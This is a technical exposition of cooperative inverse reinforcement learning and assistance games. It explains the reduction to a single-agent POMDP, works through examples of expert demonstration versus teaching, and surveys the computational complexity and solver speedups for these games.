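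In the other direction, the human and the robot can each receive a copy of any coordinator strategy before play begins. After that, they communicate only by seeing each other's actions. At the first step, both look up the prescription for $s_0$. The human knows θ, so she works out δ(θ) and takes that action, while the robot takes $a^R$. Both then see the new state and each other's actions, which is all the coordinator would have seen, so both can look up the next prescription.

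The coordinator's strategy may also depend on her past prescriptions. The players can still follow it, because they can reconstruct those prescriptions. The strategy and the starting state give the first prescription, that prescription and the next observation give the second, and so on up to the present. The same comparison with shared dice then shows that the players earn exactly what the coordinator would have earned.

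Every joint policy has a matching coordinator strategy and vice versa, so the best value is the same in both problems. An optimal coordinator strategy therefore translates into a team-optimal joint policy, not merely a person-by-person optimal one. In the left–right game, for instance, the coordinator can switch both players at once, so she does not get stuck at 6.

The argument so far has left out policies that randomize, but the players cannot gain by using them. Randomizing helps a poker player because it keeps an opponent guessing, and a team has no opponent. The players could toss every coin they might need before play begins and write down the results. Each set of results gives a deterministic joint policy, and the value of the randomized policy is the average of these policies' values, weighted by their probabilities. That average cannot exceed the value of the best deterministic joint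 policy, even if the players share a coin.

### Theorem 1 and Corollary 1

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state the result for assistance games as their Theorem 1. For any CIRL game with state space $\mathcal{S}$ and reward parameters Θ, there is a single-agent POMDP whose hidden state space has size

$$|\mathcal{S}_C| = |\mathcal{S}|\cdot|\Theta|,$$

and for every pair of policies in the game, there is a policy in the POMDP that achieves the same sum of discounted rewards. With 100 states of the world and 10 possible values of θ, the POMDP has 1,000 hidden states, whether the game lasts for five steps or five hundred. This wording covers only the translation from the game to the POMDP. To bring a solution back to the game, we also need the translation in the other direction.

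Corollary 1 describes what the solution looks like. Some optimal joint policy depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. This follows because the belief is a sufficient statistic in any POMDP. Here the coordinator sees *s*, so her belief about (*s*, θ) amounts to *s* together with *b*. The policies therefore have the form

$$a^R=\pi^R(s,b), \qquad a^H=\pi^H(s,b,\theta)=\delta_{s,b}(\theta).$$

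The human also uses θ, though the usual short statement of the corollary leaves this implicit. She must also track the robot's belief, because the prescription she follows depends on it. She has the information to do this, since she knows the plan and has seen the same history as the robot, but it would be demanding for a person making soup.

The corollary concerns *some* optimal pair, and one cannot prove it by improving the robot's policy while holding the human's fixed. Suppose the human reversed the meaning of her mug's position after every third drink. To respond optimally, the robot would have to count the drinks, because it could not interpret the mug from its belief about θ alone. Nayyar and colleagues point out that, in teams generally, if one controller's rule depends on the whole common history, the best response may too. The coordinator can avoid such policies because she chooses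 both players' rules together and can do equally well with simpler ones.

### Why most team problems do not shrink like this

A decentralized POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, is a team problem in which several agents act over time with a shared reward and separate observations. An assistance game is a special case. The coordinator's method also works for other Dec-POMDPs, but the POMDP it produces is usually much larger.

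In the general version, the agents may keep receiving private information. The coordinator's hidden state then has to include each agent's current private observation and everything the agent privately remembers, because the agent's next action can depend on all of it. Suppose two agents each receive a private signal with two possible values at every step. After ten steps, each has one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible private histories, and together they have more than a million possible combinations. The coordinator has to allow for every combination, and each prescription has to assign an action to each of an agent's 1,024 histories. Each additional step doubles the histories for each agent and quadruples the combinations.

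In a CIRL game, the human's only private information is θ, learned at the start, and the robot has none. Since θ is already part of the hidden state, the state doesn't need to include a growing record of private information. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this exponentially reduces complexity compared with a general Dec-POMDP.

Shared information does not enlarge the problem in the same way. The record of states and actions grows at every step, but the coordinator has seen all of it, and her belief summarizes what it reveals about θ. So the state hidden from her stays the same size however long the history gets.

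### What the proof assumes

Each premise does a particular job in the argument, and the table shows where.

| Premise | Where the proof uses it | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The human and the robot have a common payoff | It supplies the single reward in the coordinator's POMDP | The coordinator has no agreed quantity to maximize |
| They start from a common prior | It supplies the starting belief $b_0$ | The players calculate different beliefs from the same history and can look up different prescriptions |
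| θ is the only private information | It makes δ a function of θ alone and the robot's prescription a plain action | The hidden state also has to include whatever else a player privately knows |
| Both players see the state and each other's actions | It lets both of them update the belief and find the next prescription | One player may not know which prescription the other is following |
| Both players carry out the plan | It justifies replacing $a^H$ with δ(θ) in the transitions, rewards and belief update | The belief can become wrong, and the calculated value no longer applies |

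The players also need to remember enough of what they have seen. Nayyar and colleagues assume that the shared record only ever grows, because their belief update fails if part of the record is lost. Once the players have a plan in the form of Corollary 1, each can discard the full record but must keep the state and the belief. If the robot restarts and goes back to the prior, but the human thinks it still remembers yesterday's lesson, she will follow the prescription for a well-informed robot while the robot follows the one for a robot that has only the prior.

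The requirement that both players carry out the plan is especially strict for the human, because the belief update works by elimination. Suppose the plan has her prepare bread if she wants a sandwich and tomatoes if she wants soup. She wants a sandwich but prepares tomatoes by mistake. The robot then assigns the sandwich a probability of zero, and nothing she does later can raise it, because the update only multiplies that number. If she next does something that the plan assigns only to people who want a sandwich, the update is undefined, because every value of θ has weight zero. Neither problem can arise for the coordinator, because in its problem the human always follows her prescription.

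Even if every premise holds, the value is an average over the prior, so the best plan can fail some people completely. Suppose the person with the mug might want tea, coffee or cocoa, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The right drink is again worth 1 and a wrong one 0. She still has only two places to put the mug and can place it only once before the robot makes the drink, so the robot can make at most two different drinks. The best plan uses one position for tea and the other for coffee.

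This plan has a value of 0.9, and no other plan does better. Replacing coffee with cocoa, for example, would lower the value to 0.6. But the robot may be serving a person who wants cocoa. She would get the wrong drink wherever she put her mug, so the team-optimal plan has a value of zero for her.

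## Solving a small game by hand

The office-supplies game can be solved by hand if θ has only a few possible values. Suppose θ is 0.2, 0.49 or 0.8, each with probability one third. The human strongly prefers staples at 0.2, barely prefers staples at 0.49, and strongly prefers paperclips at 0.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let θ be any number from 0 to 1, so the figures for this simplified game are not theirs, but they can all be calculated from the payoffs below. Rewards are not discounted between rounds.

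| Bundle | θ = 0.2 | θ = 0.49 | θ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: two staples | 1.6 | 1.02 | 0.4 |
| Human: one of each | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human: two paperclips | 0.4 | 0.98 | 1.6 |
| Robot: 90 staples | 72 | 45.9 | 18 |
| Robot: 50 of each | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Robot: 90 paperclips | 18 | 44.1 | 72 |

### The robot's reply and Theorem 2

The coordinator plans backwards, so she begins with the second round. The robot has seen the human's bundle and will learn nothing more before the game ends, so it should make whatever has the highest expected value under its current belief. If *m* is the mean of θ under that belief, a bundle of *p* paperclips and *q* staples is worth

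$$\mathbb{E}[\theta p+(1-\theta)q]=mp+(1-m)q.$$

The robot therefore needs only the mean, *m*. Ninety staples are worth 90(1 − *m*), which exceeds 50 when *m* is below 4/9. Ninety paperclips are worth 90*m*, which exceeds 50 when *m* is above 5/9. Between these limits the robot should make 50 of each.

This is a small case of Theorem 2 of the 2016 paper, which covers apprenticeship games. In these games, the human and the robot take turns during a learning phase, and the robot then acts alone in a deployment phase. By the theorem, the robot's best policy in the deployment phase is the one that would be best if θ were known to equal its mean. The theorem extends a result from Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which showed how to turn an expert's actions into a probability distribution over reward functions.

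The shortcut works because no more evidence about θ can arrive and because the reward is linear in θ. If a paperclip were worth θ² instead, the robot would have to average the possible rewards rather than the possible values of θ. A robot that thought θ was equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8 should then value a paperclip at 0.34, the average of 0.04 and 0.64. Squaring the mean of θ would give 0.25.

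The mean may also not match any possible human's preference. With the same belief in the original game, *m* is 0.5 and the robot makes 50 of each, though neither possible human is close to indifferent. Each would have got 72 from a robot that knew her preference. But specialising without knowing her preference has an expected value of 45, so splitting is still the best the robot can do.

### The 27 prescriptions

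A prescription assigns one of three bundles to each of the three values of θ, so there are 3³ = 27 prescriptions. The coordinator can leave out the robot's first-round action because it has no effect. S stands for two staples, M for one of each, and P for two paperclips, and each prescription lists the bundles for θ = 0.2, 0.49 and 0.8 in that order. Under SSP, for example, the human makes two staples if θ is 0.2 or 0.49 and two paperclips if θ is 0.8.

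The robot can tell two values of θ apart only if the prescription gives them different bundles, so how well it can reply depends only on which values share a bundle. The prescriptions fall into five groups on this basis. The table gives the team's average total for each prescription, assuming the robot knows the prescription and gives its best reply.

| Values that share a bundle | Average from the robot's reply | Prescriptions and average totals |
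|---|---|---|
| All three | 50.00 | SSS 51.01, MMM 51.00, PPP 50.99 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 50.00 | MSM 51.01, PSP 51.01, SMS 51.00, PMP 51.00, SPS 50.99, MPM 50.99 |
| 0.49 and 0.8 | 62.70 | SPP 64.09, SMM 63.90, MPP 63.89, MSS 63.51, PMM 63.50, PSS 63.31 |
| 0.2 and 0.49 | 63.30 | SSP 64.71, SSM 64.51, MMP 64.50, MMS 64.10, PPM 64.09, PPS 63.89 |
| None | 64.67 | SMP 66.07, MSP 65.87, SPM 65.86, PSM 65.47, MPS 65.46, PMS 65.27 |

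The best prescription is SMP, at 66.07. The other five prescriptions that separate all three values also beat every prescription above them in the table. Even PMS, in which the paperclip lover makes staples and the staple lover makes paperclips, does better than SSP, provided that the robot knows which type of human makes which bundle. The information the robot gets from the human's bundle matters more than the bundle's direct value. Her bundle adds between 0.59 and 1.41 to the average, a spread of 0.82 across prescriptions, while full separation improves the robot's reply by 1.37 over the next best group.

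The second row illustrates that information has value only if it changes what the robot does. A prescription such as SMS lets the robot identify the nearly indifferent human with certainty. The team gains nothing from this, because the robot makes 50 of each for her and also makes 50 of each when it cannot tell the other two apart.

### Expert demonstration against the team optimum

The 2016 paper calls SSP demonstration by an expert. In the first round, each human makes the bundle that is worth most to her and ignores its effect on the robot's belief. At θ = 0.49, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. The next table shows the robot's reasoning under SSP and SMP.

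| Prescription | Human makes | Belief in 0.2, 0.49, 0.8 | Mean of θ | Expected value of 90 staples / 50 of each / 90 paperclips | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP | Two staples | ½, ½, 0 | 0.345 | 58.95 / 50 / 31.05 | 90 staples |
| SSP | One of each | Undefined | – | – | – |
| SSP | Two paperclips | 0, 0, 1 | 0.8 | 18 / 50 / 72 | 90 paperclips |
| SMP | Two staples | 1, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 72 / 50 / 18 | 90 staples |
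| SMP | One of each | 0, 1, 0 | 0.49 | 45.9 / 50 / 44.1 | 50 of each |
| SMP | Two paperclips | 0, 0, 1 | 0.8 | 18 / 50 / 72 | 90 paperclips |

Under SSP, the nearly indifferent human acts the same way as the staple lover, so the robot makes her 90 staples, which she values at 45.9. Under SMP, she makes one of each instead, which loses her 0.02 immediately but gains her 4.10 from the robot's better response.

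| | θ = 0.2 | θ = 0.49 | θ = 0.8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstration (SSP) | 73.60 | 46.92 | 73.60 | 64.71 |
| Team optimum (SMP) | 73.60 | 51.00 | 73.60 | 66.07 |
| Robot already knows θ | 73.60 | 51.02 | 73.60 | 66.07 |

The last row is an upper bound for any joint policy. If the robot knew θ from the start, the human would keep her 0.02. Averaged over the three humans, that gain is less than 0.01, so the robot's initial ignorance of θ barely lowers the value of the best pair of policies.

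Under SSP the human never makes one of each, so the earlier table leaves the robot's reply to it undefined, and any reply is consistent with the robot's best response. That reply determines whether the pair can improve. If the robot would reply with 50 of each, the human with θ = 0.49 does better by switching to one of each, and the pair moves to the team optimum. If it would reply with 90 staples, switching would give her 46.90 instead of 46.92, so she doesn't switch. The robot never sees one of each, so it has no reason to change its reply either. The pair is then person-by-person optimal and stays at 64.71. The coordinator avoids this outcome, as in the left–right game, by changing both rules together.

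The trap also disappears if the robot expects experts to make occasional mistakes, and to make small ones far more often than large ones. Making one of each lowers the nearly indifferent human's payoff by 0.02, and would lower either of the others' by 0.6. A robot that sees a human make one of each would therefore conclude that θ is almost certainly 0.49 and make 50 of each. The nearly indifferent human can then teach the robot without any prior agreement about what making one of each means, as long as she knows that the robot reasons this way.

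### When θ can be any number from 0 to 1

In the published game, θ is uniform on [0, 1], so there are now infinitely many prescriptions and the coordinator can't list them. But the robot's rule still assigns one of three replies to each of three bundles, which makes 27 possible rules. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues point out that in games of this one-exchange form, one can search the robot's rules alone and pair each with the human's best response to it.

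The best rule is the natural one, in which the robot replies to two staples with 90 staples, to one of each with 50 of each, and to two paperclips with 90 paperclips. The human is then choosing between three totals for the whole game:

- 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ);
- 51 of each, worth 51;
- 92 paperclips, worth 92θ.

The middle option beats the staples when 51 ≥ 92(1 − θ), or θ ≥ 41/92. It beats the paperclips when θ ≤ 51/92. She therefore makes one of each when θ is in [41/92, 51/92] (roughly 0.446 to 0.554), which is the interval Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report.

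The robot's replies are still its best ones when the human behaves like this. If she makes two staples, θ is uniform between 0 and 41/92, with a mean of about 0.22, well below 4/9. If she makes one of each, the mean is 0.5. If she makes two paperclips, the mean is about 0.78, well above 5/9. So each player's rule is a best response to the other's.

The averages come from integrating over θ. Under expert demonstration the human makes two staples below θ = 0.5 and two paperclips above it, and the robot specialises to match. The average total is

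$$\int_0^1 92\max(\theta,1-\theta)\,d\theta = 92\times 0.75 = 69.$$

The team optimum improves on this only inside the interval. The improvement is greatest at θ = 0.5, where 51 of each replaces a total worth 46, and it falls in a straight line to zero at both ends. It is therefore a triangle with height 5 and base 10/92, and the average becomes

$$69+\tfrac12\cdot 5\cdot\tfrac{10}{92}\approx 69.27.$$

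If the robot learns nothing from the human and always makes 50 of each, she makes whatever she likes best and adds an average of 1.5 to the robot's 50, for a total of 51.5. A robot that knew θ from the start would raise the average to 69.28, barely above the team optimum.

### What Theorem 3 establishes

Theorem 3 of the 2016 paper says that there are apprenticeship games in which expert demonstration is not the human's best response to a robot that expects it. If $\pi^E$ is the expert's policy and br(π) is the other player's best response to π, then in these games

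$$\mathrm{br}(\mathrm{br}(\pi^E))\neq\pi^E.$$

The office-supplies game proves this. An expert makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. The robot's best response to such an expert is the natural rule above, but a human who faces that rule makes one of each throughout the interval. At θ = 0.49, for instance, she departs from the behaviour the robot assumes, because she anticipates its response.

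Hadfield-Menell writes out both players' rules in his thesis. The robot's reply when the human chooses one of each depends entirely on the case θ = 0.5, which almost never occurs for an expert under a uniform prior. The proof works, but as in the three-value game, it depends on the robot having a sensible reply to a choice it expects never to see.

The theorem establishes only that, in some games, a robot that assumes it is watching an expert gives the human a reason to behave differently. It doesn't imply that robots should stop learning from experts. If θ could be only 0.2 or 0.8, for example, expert demonstration would be team-optimal, because the human would make two staples in one case and two paperclips in the other, and receive the full 73.6 in both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to choose demonstrations that teach quickly instead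 of ones that maximize reward. Their examples show how this could happen, but don't establish whether users actually do it.

### How much teaching is worth

In the published game, teaching adds 0.27 points to 69, or about 0.4 per cent. Replacing a robot that learns nothing with one that learns from an expert adds 17.5 points. The robot can already infer from an expert's bundle which item she prefers, and that is usually enough to choose the right reply. Only about 11 per cent of possible humans lie in the interval where teaching changes what they do, and most of these gain much less than 5 points.

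If the robot's output were ten times as large, the gain from teaching would grow roughly tenfold, but so would the payoff without teaching, so teaching would still add about 0.4 per cent. Three other changes have a larger effect.

The prior can put more weight on people for whom expert demonstration works badly. In the three-value game, one human in three is nearly indifferent, and teaching raises the average by 1.36, or about 2 per cent.

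The gain from teaching also grows if the reply that only teaching can elicit becomes more valuable. Suppose the robot could make 60 of each item instead of 50. After an expert's demonstration, it would still make only the item she prefers, since 90 of those have an expected value of 67.5. But a human who taught the robot could end the game with 61 of each, which she would prefer for any θ between about 0.34 and 0.66. Both the height and the base of the triangle triple, so the gain rises ninefold, to 2.45.

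Finally, expert behaviour can make goals harder to tell apart. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give an example with toy blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the human and then the robot each add one more. A wide shape requires both new blocks at the side, while a tall shape requires one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block adds 1 point and each wrong one subtracts 1. An expert who wants the wide shape must place her block at the side, while one who wants the tall shape has no preference and picks each place half the time.

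Suppose the robot starts with a 20 per cent probability that the human wants the wide shape. If she places her block at the side, the probability rises only to (0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × ½) = ⅓ by Bayes' rule. The robot then puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. A human who wants the wide shape scores 0 instead of 2, and no move of hers could have produced that shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that this happens whenever the initial probability is below one third, even if the robot assumes that she never makes a mistake.

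Yet she and the robot could avoid the failure without giving up any reward. If humans who want the tall shape always start on top, a block at the side can only mean the wide shape, and everyone scores 2. At the 20 per cent prior, the average score rises from 1.6 to 2, a gain of 25 per cent. The same paper proves that if every goal can have its own signal without reducing the human's reward, one round of best responses starting from a slightly noisy expert finds an optimal pair. The office-supplies game falls just outside that class, because one of its signals reduces the reward by 0.02.

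### The navigation experiment of 2016

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching on a problem too large for exhaustive search. For the first half of the available time, a simulated human steered a robot around a grid while the robot observed. The robot then restarted from a random position and moved on its own. The reward in each cell was a weighted sum of features, each strongest at one location and fading with distance. Both players knew where the features were centred, but only the human knew the weights, which made up θ. The weights ranged from −1 to 1, so a feature could raise or lower the reward near its centre.

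The robot estimated the weights by maximum-entropy IRL, a method that assumes better paths are more likely but not certain, and then acted on its estimate. The human followed one of two policies. As an expert, she collected as much reward as she could during the demonstration. As an instructor, she chose the path τ that maximized

$$\phi(\tau)^\top\theta-\eta\,\lVert\phi_\theta-\phi(\tau)\rVert^2.$$

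Here φ(τ) is the total of each feature along the path, and $\phi_\theta$ is the total the robot would expect on average from someone with weights θ. The first term is her own reward. The second penalizes a path that would mislead the robot about θ, and η sets the balance between the two. The rule only approximates her best response, which would take a lot of computation to find. In the paper's illustrated example, the expert goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little about anything else. The instructor visits both areas of high reward.

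The experiment used 500 randomly drawn sets of weights, with three features and with ten, and tested both policies on the same sets. The main measure was regret, the reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate instead of the true weights. The other two measures were the divergence between the behaviour that the estimated and true weights imply, and the distance between the estimated and true rewards. Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives the averages, and lower is better on all three measures.

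| Features | Demonstration | Regret | Divergence in behaviour | Distance between rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Expert | 11.3 | 5.53 | 9.7 |
| 3 | Instructive | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | Expert | 16.1 | 6.2 | 15.3 |
| 10 | Instructive | 4.3 | 2.4 | 13.3 |

Instructive demonstrations did better on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001). Regret fell by about 98 per cent with three features and 73 per cent with ten. With ten features, the error in the robot's estimate of the rewards fell only slightly, from 15.3 to 13.3, but the robot had learned enough to choose good routes without recovering the whole reward function.

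A follow-up experiment varied how close to optimal the robot expected the human's path to be. Regret was lowest at an intermediate setting. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from any path. If it expects an optimal path instead, many different weights predict the same one, so the human's path cannot show which of them is correct. Similarly, a perfect expert makes two staples whether θ is 0.2 or 0.49.

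These gains are much larger than the 0.4 per cent in the office-supplies game, but the two figures measure different things. Regret covers only the robot's performance after the demonstration. It leaves out any reward the instructor gave up while teaching, so it is not the team's total payoff.

More importantly, both players were simulated in both conditions. The simulated instructor knew the exact weights and which learning algorithm the robot used, and the experimenters tuned its η in advance. The experiment therefore shows how much this kind of robot can gain from a teacher designed for it. It provides no evidence that people teach this way, or that they would if they understood the robot less well. A follow-up paper, *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), argued that solving these games for real users would also require mathematical models of how people think, and based its own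 solution on models from cognitive science.

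## What the computation costs

The office-supplies game had one exchange and three bundles, so a page of arithmetic was enough to solve it. Realistic games are much larger, so a designer needs to know how quickly the computation grows with the size of the game.

### The classes involved

Complexity theorists usually turn a planning problem into a yes-or-no question, such as whether any policy has a value of at least *K*. They sort these problems into classes by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. The table gives a complete planning problem for each of four classes, assuming a limited number of steps.

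| Class | What membership means | A complete planning problem |
|---|---|---|
| P | A computer can find the answer in polynomial time, meaning time that grows like a fixed power of the length of the problem's description | Solving an MDP |
| NP | A computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take far longer | Solving a POMDP in which nothing happens by chance |
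| PSPACE | A polynomial amount of memory is enough, however long the calculation takes | Solving a POMDP |
| NEXP | A computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and the solution itself may be exponentially long | Solving a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents |

Each class contains the ones above it. Most theorists believe that P is smaller than NP and PSPACE, but nobody has proved it. P is provably smaller than NEXP, so no polynomial-time method for Dec-POMDPs can exist.

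The entry for Dec-POMDPs comes from *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) by Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, who first published the result in 2000. Their proof encodes a large tiling puzzle as a short game. The puzzle is to decide whether a square grid can be filled with tiles when only certain tiles may be adjacent. In the game, each of two agents privately learns the position of one square and then names a tile for it. They lose a point if their squares are neighbours and the tiles break the adjacency rules, or if they name different tiles for the same square. Neither agent knows which square the other has, so they can be sure of never losing a point only if both follow the same valid tiling of the whole grid. For a grid with 1,024 squares on each side, the game can reveal both positions bit by bit in only 40 steps, but each agent's policy must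 cover more than a million squares.

This proof relies on both agents receiving private information during play. In an assistance game, the robot receives none, and the human receives all of hers at the start. The coordinator can therefore solve the game with a polynomial amount of memory, provided the game has no more steps than its description has symbols. It works through the possible courses of play one branch at a time, reusing the same memory for each. There are a great many prescriptions to try, but each is a list with one action per value of θ, so storing one takes little memory.

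Hadfield-Menell and colleagues claimed in 2016 that reducing an assistance game to a single-agent POMDP gives an exponential saving in computation. Bernstein and colleagues explain that exact methods for POMDPs take exponential time in the worst case, while methods for Dec-POMDPs probably need doubly exponential time. If exponential time means 2¹⁰, or 1,024, operations, doubly exponential time means 2 to the power of 1,024, a number with 309 digits.

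### A fixed human does not make the problem easy

The problem stays hard even when the human's behaviour is fixed in advance and only the robot's policy remains to be chosen. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) studied this case in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, using a hidden-goal MDP in which the assistant sees the world and the human's actions but not her goal. They proved that finding the best assistant policy is PSPACE-complete. This holds even if the world is deterministic, because the human's policy can be random, and that randomness can stand in for the chance events of any POMDP.

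The proof turns a logic puzzle into an assistance problem. The puzzle is a list of clauses about true-or-false variables, which two parties take turns setting. The human sets hers by tossing a coin, and the assistant chooses his. The human's hidden goal is one of the clauses, drawn at random, and the assistant scores 1 if that clause ends up true. Since he does not know which clause it is, he can guarantee a score of 1 only if he can make every clause true however the coins land.

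Suppose the human sets *x* to true or false with equal probability, the assistant sees *x* and then sets *y*, and the score is the fraction of clauses satisfied. If the clauses are "*x* or *y*" and "not *x* or not *y*", the assistant can always score 1 by setting *y* to the opposite of *x*. If they are "*x* or *y*" and "*x* or not *y*", the assistant can satisfy only one of them when *x* is false, so the expected score is 0.75. With many variables and clauses, deciding whether an expected score of 1 is possible is as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

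Fern and colleagues call such cases "quite pathological", because the human's actions reveal almost nothing about her goal until it is too late to help. Realistic cases may be much easier. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) analyses a narrower model in which the assistant offers to help with one action at each step. The human accepts whenever that action suits her goal, and a bad offer does her no harm. A file manager that suggests folders works roughly like this.

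A simple rule does well in this model. The assistant keeps a list of the goals consistent with what the human has done, and offers the action that suits the largest share of them, weighted by their prior probabilities. If she rejects the offer, her response rules out at least half of the remaining probability. With 1,000 equally likely folders, the assistant makes fewer than ten wrong suggestions on average before she reaches the right one, because halving 1,000 ten times leaves less than one. In general, the expected number of wrong suggestions is at most the entropy of the prior over goals, measured in bits. The rule takes little computation, whereas finding the exact best policy is still PSPACE-complete and may be infeasible.

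### The coordinator's actions

In a full assistance game, the human's behaviour is also part of what has to be chosen, and this is where much of the difficulty reappears. The coordinator's POMDP has only |𝒮|·|Θ| hidden states. But each of her actions combines a prescription for the human with an action for the robot, so the number of actions is

$$|\mathcal{A}^H|^{|\Theta|}\cdot|\mathcal{A}^R|.$$

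In the cooking game of Malik and colleagues, each player has four actions: prepare bread, meat or tomatoes, or do nothing. Going from two recipes to ten multiplies the number of hidden states by only five, but increases the number of coordinator actions from 4² × 4 = 64 to 4¹⁰ × 4 = 4,194,304.

The number of plans grows faster still, because a plan for several steps must specify what to do after each possible observation. In the two-recipe game, the coordinator sees one of four human actions after the first step. A two-step plan therefore has one of 64 actions for the first step and one of 64 for each of the four observations, so there are 64⁵ plans, or just over a billion. A solver can discard many of these, but it must first generate them or find another way to rule them out. The 2016 paper acknowledged that the reduced problem has a much larger set of actions and "may still be very challenging".

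### Computing the human's action inside the plan

Malik and colleagues removed the prescriptions from the search without losing the optimum. In the office-supplies game, one can list the robot's 27 rules and pair each with the human's best response. Their method does the same for games with many steps.

A plan σ for the robot consists of an action $a^R$ to take now and a rule *v* for choosing the next plan. If the human does $a^H$ and the world moves to *s′*, the robot continues with the plan $v(a^H,s')$. Let $\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta)$ be the value of starting plan σ in state *s* when the human wants θ and responds as well as she can. A solver works backwards from the last step, so when it evaluates σ it has already computed the α-values of every plan that might follow.

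It can then calculate what each of the human's actions is worth to her:

$$Q_\sigma(s,\theta,a^H)=R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a^H,a^R)\,\alpha_{v(a^H,s')}(s',\theta).$$

The coordinator wants the prescription δ that maximizes the average of these values under her belief *b*. Once σ is fixed, the term for each θ depends only on the action that δ assigns to that θ. She can therefore maximize the terms separately:

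$$\max_{\delta}\sum_{\theta}b(\theta)\,Q_\sigma(s,\theta,\delta(\theta))=\sum_{\theta}b(\theta)\max_{a^H}Q_\sigma(s,\theta,a^H).$$

This gives the modified Bellman update,

$$\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta)=\max_{a^H}Q_\sigma(s,\theta,a^H).$$

The best plan from state *s* has the highest average $\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta)$. In the ten-recipe game, the solver compares four actions for each of ten recipes, 40 in all, instead of 4¹⁰ prescriptions.

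The coordinator's original Bellman equation required choosing δ as a whole, because each part of it affected what the robot would infer. In the modified update, σ already specifies how the robot will respond to every action. The human's choice for one θ cannot change those responses, so the choice for each θ can be made separately.

In the example of the person who asks for tea or coffee by placing her mug on the left or the right, the robot has four possible rules: always make tea, always make coffee, make tea for left and coffee for right, or the reverse. If the probability that she wants coffee is 60 per cent, the rules have values of 0.4, 0.6, 1 and 1 when she responds optimally to each. The solver doesn't have to list her prescriptions. It also avoids getting stuck as alternating best responses can, because it compares all the robot's rules instead of improving one from a given start.

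The method depends on the human knowing everything the robot knows. *Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez, Delage and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to longer chains, such as a line of self-driving vehicles in which each receives all the data from those ahead. The planner chooses an action for the least informed player first, then for each better-informed player in turn. Without such a chain, choosing the agents' rules for even a single step can be NP-hard. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), this is true of two agents even if one has only two actions and the other three.

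### What the new update could solve in 2018

Malik and colleagues timed both updates on a version of the cooking game with two ingredients, so each player had three actions.

| Recipes | Coordinator's actions | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 81 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | 243 | Failed | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | 729 | Failed | 0.22 seconds |
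| 6 | 2,187 | Failed | 0.31 seconds |

With four or more recipes, the standard method ran out of memory on a computer with 16 gigabytes. With three recipes, the modified update was about 3,500 times faster than the standard method. The modified update reduces the number of actions at each step by a factor of only 27, but this reduction compounds as the solver builds longer plans.

Both methods scaled worse with the number of ingredients than with the number of recipes. With three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. An extra recipe adds one case to each evaluation, but an extra ingredient gives the robot another action and another human action to plan for. If the robot and the human each have *n* actions, the robot has *n* first actions and *n* replies to each of the *n* human actions, which gives *n*ⁿ⁺¹ two-step plans.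 This is 81 for three actions, 1,024 for four and about 134 million for eight.

The researchers also added the update to two approximate solvers. One of these, point-based value iteration, calculates values only at a sample of beliefs. In a game with five ingredients, the standard version found a plan worth 0 after an hour, while the modified version reached the maximum of 0.9025. The modified version also reached the maximum with six and seven ingredients. The other solver, POMCP, estimates values by simulating possible futures. With four ingredients and four recipes, the modified version averaged 0.63 after 30,000 simulations, compared with 0.43 for the standard version. One of the games they solved had about 10¹⁰ states.

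In a game with three ingredients and two recipes, the human's best policy was to prepare tomatoes if she wanted soup and to do nothing if she wanted a sandwich. Doing nothing would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but here the robot could infer from it which meal to make. In the games compared, pairs that played optimally always made the right meal, whereas a robot that treated the human as an expert working alone failed up to half the time. The same update can also handle humans who do not always choose their best action.

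### A limit on approximation

The modified update removes the number of recipes from the exponent, but the number of robot plans still grows exponentially with the number of human actions. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that even an approximate answer can be hard to compute. They considered games in which the human acts once, the robot replies once, and one planner chooses both policies. Finding a pair of policies guaranteed to earn more than 1 − 1/e of the optimum, about 63 per cent, is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method can do it for every such game unless P = NP.

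Their proof uses games in which the human's actions are pure signals, like buttons. For example, suppose she needs one of six tools, each equally likely, and the robot can bring her one toolbox:

| Toolbox | Contents |
|---|---|
| A | Hammer, saw, drill |
| B | Wrench, file, pliers |
| C | Hammer, saw, wrench, file |

She has two buttons, so the robot can use at most two toolboxes. The best plan assigns one button to A and the other to B, and she always gets the tool she needs. Finding the best plan is the same as choosing the two toolboxes that together contain the most tools.

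This is an instance of the maximum coverage problem, in which one chooses *k* sets to cover as many items as possible. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of the best coverage is NP-hard. Any coverage problem can be written as an assistance game with *k* buttons, so the same limit applies to assistance games.

With two buttons and 100 toolboxes, a computer can try all 4,950 pairs. With 20 buttons, there are more than 10²⁰ selections. The problem is also easy if she has a separate button for every tool. It is hard when she has many buttons but too few to distinguish everything she might want.

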